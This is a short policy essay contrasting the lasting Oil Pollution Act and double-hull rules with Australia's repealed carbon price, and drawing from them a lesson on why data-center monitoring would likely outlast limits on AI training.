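Public attention to the Exxon Valdez faded long ago, but the Oil Pollution Act is still in force. Both parties had voted for it, so neither could win much by promising repeal. The Coast Guard already had staff to enforce it, and a small tax on each barrel of oil paid for a fund to clean up spills, although Congress has let the tax lapse more than once. The law also phased out single-hull tankers by 2015. Repeal would have let competitors use cheaper ships, so shipowners who had paid for double hulls had little to gain from it. The United States acted alone at first, but in 1992 the International Maritime Organization adopted double-hull rules for tankers worldwide, partly because shipowners wanted access to American ports.

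Australia's carbon price lasted only two years. Julia Gillard's Labor government got it through the lower house in 2011 by 74 votes to 72, with no support from the main opposition parties. From July 2012, large emitters paid 23 Australian dollars for each tonne of carbon dioxide. Tony Abbott, the opposition leader, promised to "axe the tax", won the 2013 election and repealed the carbon price in July 2014. Companies had to pay it every year, so repeal saved them money immediately.

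Other parts of the program survived. Abbott kept the tax cuts and higher pensions that Gillard had introduced to compensate households. He tried to abolish the Clean Energy Finance Corporation, a public fund that lends to renewable energy projects, but the Senate refused. The fund had money, staff and borrowers who wanted it to continue, while few voters felt they personally benefited from the carbon price.

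Monitoring equipment in data centers would resemble double hulls, because companies would save little by removing it once they had paid for it. A limit on training would be more like the carbon price, because a company would lose sales every month it held back a better model and could start recovering them as soon as the limit ended. Even a well-funded agency with trained inspectors would struggle to protect such a limit if one party had promised to repeal it.
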